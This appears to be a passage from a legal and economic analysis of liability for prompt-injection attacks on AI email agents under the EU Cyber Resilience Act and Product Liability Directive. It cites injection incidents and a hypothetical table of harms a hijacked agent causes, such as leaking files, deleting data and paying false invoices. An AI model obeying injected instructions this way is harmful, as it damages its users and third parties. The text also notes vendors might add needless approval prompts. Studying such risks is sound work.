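Anderson argued in 2001, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, that insecurity was "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to the technical problems many security specialists then blamed. Anderson and Moore later compared insecure computers to air pollution, because the people who connect them to a network don't bear the full consequences. Economists call this an externality. *Information Security Economics* gives an example from 2000, when Hal Varian found that people spent less on anti-virus software than they logically should have. At the time, a typical virus used the infected computer to attack someone else, so the computer's owner had little to gain from removing it.

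Buyers also can't see how secure a product is. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer an average price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on the market falls. Anderson and Moore think many software markets work partly this way.

Suppose a safeguard for an email agent costs $12 per customer per year and prevents an average of $30 in losses. Of that $30, the customer would have borne $18, other people whose messages are in the mailbox $10, and the vendor $2. Customers should be willing to pay up to $18 for the safeguard, but a rival can advertise the same protection without building it. This creates a lemons problem, in which customers who can't tell the difference won't pay extra, so the vendor won't spend $12 to save itself $2.

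Better information would not remove the externality. A $25 safeguard would still prevent $30 of loss, but the customer and the vendor together would save only $20, so they would do without it. A vendor that had to pay the full $30 would install the safeguard in both cases.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security are often as ignorant as buyers, unlike the sellers in Akerlof's model, who know what they are selling. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. AI agent vendors partly fit both descriptions. They have test results that customers never see, but many developers of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had reported near-perfect results. Liability could help even when sellers are ignorant,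 because a vendor that pays for failures has a reason to find out how often they happen.

### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of its duties take effect on 11 December 2027.

Suppose a vendor sells the inbox agent as a program that customers install, with a model that the vendor built and runs on its own servers. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer developed the software for it, or was responsible for that software's development, and the product could not perform one of its functions without the processing. The model meets both conditions, so the Act covers both the installed program and the model.

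If customers can reach the same agent only through a website, the Act probably doesn't apply. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) interprets the European Commission's final guidance, published in July 2026, to mean that users must be able to operate the software on their side for the Act to apply, and that software running remotely usually falls outside it. An injection that works on both versions of an agent could therefore put the vendor in breach of the Act for only one of them. A phone app could bring the online service back within scope, because the Act's introductory notes give the example of an app that needs its maker's online service. A separate EU directive on network security applies to larger cloud providers.

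A company that sells an agent under its own name has the duties of a manufacturer even if it rents the model. The law firm CMS's *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included* makes this point and names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks. The rented model may not count as part of the product, since the vendor didn't develop it. But the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains that the vendor must assess outside services on which its product's security depends. A firm that only uses the agent for its own email is not a manufacturer under the Act.

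### Whether prompt injection is a "known exploitable vulnerability"

The central rule, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex I Essential cybersecurity requirements*, requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This requirement holds "where applicable" and "on the basis of" the manufacturer's risk assessment.

Under the Act, a vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. It is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. Neither definition depends on whether a fix exists. A model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads fits the first definition easily, and EchoLeak and the later Copilot leaks suggest that this tendency was exploitable in some agents on sale.

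The Act doesn't define "known". A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) lists several ways in which a manufacturer may come to know of a vulnerability:

- A public database, such as the CVE list, contains it.
- A researcher reports it privately.
- The manufacturer's own tests reveal it.
- Reliable media report it prominently.

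On this reading, a vendor would gain nothing by leaving a flaw without a CVE number, as Anthropic, Google and GitHub did after Aonan Guan's reports. Google's page of known issues for Antigravity would also be good evidence of what Google knew.

Taken literally, the rule could keep almost every email or browser agent off the market, but the reference to risk assessment makes that unlikely. The Commission's draft guidance leaves the manufacturer to decide whether it can release the product securely, given how severe and exploitable the vulnerability is and how much harm it could do. The law firm Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) finds the same approach in the final guidance, with the limit that cost, commercial strategy and the manufacturer's appetite for risk are not enough to justify leaving a known vulnerability unaddressed.

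Vendors also can't rely on warnings alone. SCHUTZWERK reads the guidance as ruling out vague disclaimers that shift an unresolved design problem to the customer. Under that reading, vendors would find it harder to answer a vulnerability report by saying that the user accepted the risk, as some have done.

According to Orrick, a manufacturer that can't adequately address a risk with the available measures may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For the inbox agent, this could mean restrictions like those in Meta's Rule of Two, such as requiring approval for messages to new recipients.

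On the most plausible reading, the Act treats a particular leak differently from the model's general susceptibility to prompt injection. If a researcher has reported that an agent leaks data through image addresses, and engineers know how to block such leaks, the vendor would struggle to justify releasing the agent with that leak. The general susceptibility would instead be a risk that the vendor has to reduce and document. The Act does not specify how much risk may remain, or whether an attack success rate of 1% would be low enough.

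No regulator can enforce this requirement before December 2027. Agents placed on the market before then will be exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A new model might count as a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the security requirements, but an ordinary security update generally would not. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

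### The duty to report attacks

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. Unlike the main duties, these reporting duties apply to products already on sale.

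Few known prompt injection incidents would have triggered a report. The Act requires one only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Researchers appear to have found the Copilot leaks before criminals did, and vendors can't report thefts they never notice. SCHUTZWERK notes that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, doesn't treat a published attack method as active exploitation unless someone has observed its use. The unauthorised release of Cline CLI in February 2026 would have been a stronger case for reporting, if the duty had applied then and if the Act covers Cline's open-source program.

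From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a procedure for handling outside reports and a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Cline's treatment of Adnan Khan's report would be hard to reconcile with those duties. CMS puts the maximum penalty for breaking the Act at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover. The fines go to public authorities, so they don't compensate the victim.

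### Which losses a victim can claim

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have excluded products first sold on that day. The EU published a correction in May 2026.

Each member state must write the Directive into its own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and drafts elsewhere already differed in their interpretation. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland had not published a draft.

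The Directive defines software as a product. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) takes this to include cloud services, so a person harmed by the website version of the inbox agent could have a claim even if the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover that version. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show that the vendor was careless.

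However, the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Suppose an injected email makes the agent harm the firm's owner in several ways. The table shows which of these harms the Directive covers, assuming she can prove a defect.

| What the hijacked agent does | Can she claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the firm's price list to a stranger | No | The data are professional, and copying does not destroy or corrupt them |
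| Deletes the firm's accounts | No | The data are professional |
| Deletes her family photographs | Yes | The data are private and the agent destroyed them |
| Sends her private emails to a stranger | Probably not | Copying does not destroy or corrupt data |
| Pays a false invoice from her personal account | Probably not | The list does not include purely financial loss |
| Turns off her home heating, so that a pipe bursts and floods the house | Yes | The house is not used exclusively for work |

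She could claim for the theft of her emails if it caused medically recognised psychological harm. She could also claim financial losses that result from a listed kind of damage, such as the cost of recovering the photographs. The new law has no minimum claim, whereas the old one excluded the first €500 of property damage.

Companies can't claim under the Directive, because it protects only natural persons. Most of the attacks in the earlier cases stole documents, passwords or keys, so the Directive would rarely compensate their victims. Those victims may have claims under data-protection law, contract or national negligence rules, all of which the Directive leaves in place. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill gaps in those national rules, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

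### Proving that an agent was defective

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. A vendor could argue that nobody should expect perfect resistance to injection, especially after OpenAI publicly called a complete solution unlikely. The owner could answer that the vendor sold the agent to read email, which includes email from strangers. Courts must consider the vendor's instructions and any reasonably foreseeable use, which may include users ignoring those instructions. The owner can't win just by showing that a competitor sells a safer agent.

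The owner might be unable to reproduce the attack, and the vendor would hold much of the evidence. If the owner's claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant documents, such as test results and earlier reports of the same attack. If the vendor fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. A similar presumption applies if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, which might include deleting photographs when asked to summarise email.

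Under the Directive, the court presumes a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help someone win compensation once the Act's main duties begin.

The Directive has no defence for a known defect that nobody can repair. A vendor can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, but researchers described prompt injection in 2022. An attacker's involvement does not reduce what the vendor owes, but the victim's own fault can. A vendor might argue that a user who had switched off approval prompts was at fault.

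An agent placed on the market before 9 December 2026 stays under the old law, though Jones Day thinks a substantial modification or update could bring it under the new one. Vendors replace the models in their agents every few months, so courts may have to decide when an updated agent becomes a new product. No court could apply the new rules before 9 December 2026, and the first rulings on hijacked agents may be years away.

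### The vendor, the model supplier and the employer

The company that sells the agent under its own name is the easiest to claim against. A supplier of a defective component is also liable, and this could include the company that rents out the model. The owner could claim the whole amount from either company, and the two would then divide the cost between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the owner can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

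The Directive excuses a component maker if the defect came from the design of the finished product, so a model supplier could argue in its defence that the vendor gave the agent too many powers. The vendor would reply that the model followed a stranger's instructions. Security teams already have this disagreement over who should make repairs, and in a liability case a court would have to settle it. An employer that uses the agent unchanged is generally not liable as a manufacturer, although it may be liable to its own customers under other laws.

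Contracts can't remove an injured person's rights under the Directive, but businesses can agree on who bears the final cost. Contracts matter even more for losses outside the Directive, such as the stolen price list. Software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over some period. If the firm pays $360 a year for the agent and the cap is one year's fees, it bears at least $49,640 of a $50,000 loss of business. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small firm usually has to accept the vendor's terms.

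In the US, the contract more often decides who bears the loss. Product liability is mainly state law, and state courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. They also generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss, so a US business whose agent leaked its documents would usually have to rely on its contract, unless it could prove something like fraud. The UK is considering rules closer to the EU's. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, and The Legal 500 expects the final report in late 2027.

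### The case against making vendors pay

Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. A €200,000 security assessment comes to €2 per customer for a company with 100,000 customers, but €200 for one with 1,000. Small firms can also become liable for a model they rent and can't retrain, while their contract with the supplier may limit how much they can recover from the supplier. EU lawmakers made some allowances, such as exempting small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

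The rules may also delay useful products. Cybersecurity Magazine's *Trustworthy AI navigating conformity with the EU Cyber Resilience Act* warns that manufacturers must link every identified risk to a control, and that without automation this work could become a bottleneck. A vendor facing unpredictable claims might also withhold a feature that most users would want. In theory, a vendor that pays for exactly the harm it causes will still release any agent that does more good than harm, but courts can't measure harm that precisely. Vendors might also add approval requests that protect them in court more than they protect users.

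Critics quoted in ITPro's *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"* feared that reporting would create a central collection of unpatched flaws that would attract attackers, and that short deadlines would lead to botched repairs. This concern is especially relevant to prompt injection, because a reported attack may keep working after the vendor has blocked one version of it.

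Another objection is that the law rewards paperwork. Freshfields advises companies to record the reason for every decision about a vulnerability, and SCHUTZWERK recommends five sets of records. A vendor could produce all of them and sell the same agent as before. But good records won't defeat a claim under the Directive if the agent was unsafe, and a court can order the vendor to disclose them. A file showing that the vendor knew about a leak and chose not to fix it would help the victim.

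Many of these objections apply more strongly to the Cyber Resilience Act, whose duties don't depend on what kind of loss an attack causes. The Directive is too narrow to put much pressure on the makers of business agents. In the earlier example, others bore $28 of the vendor's $30 in expected losses. If those losses came entirely from stolen business documents, the Directive would not make the vendor pay any of the $28, so the $12 safeguard would still look like a bad investment.
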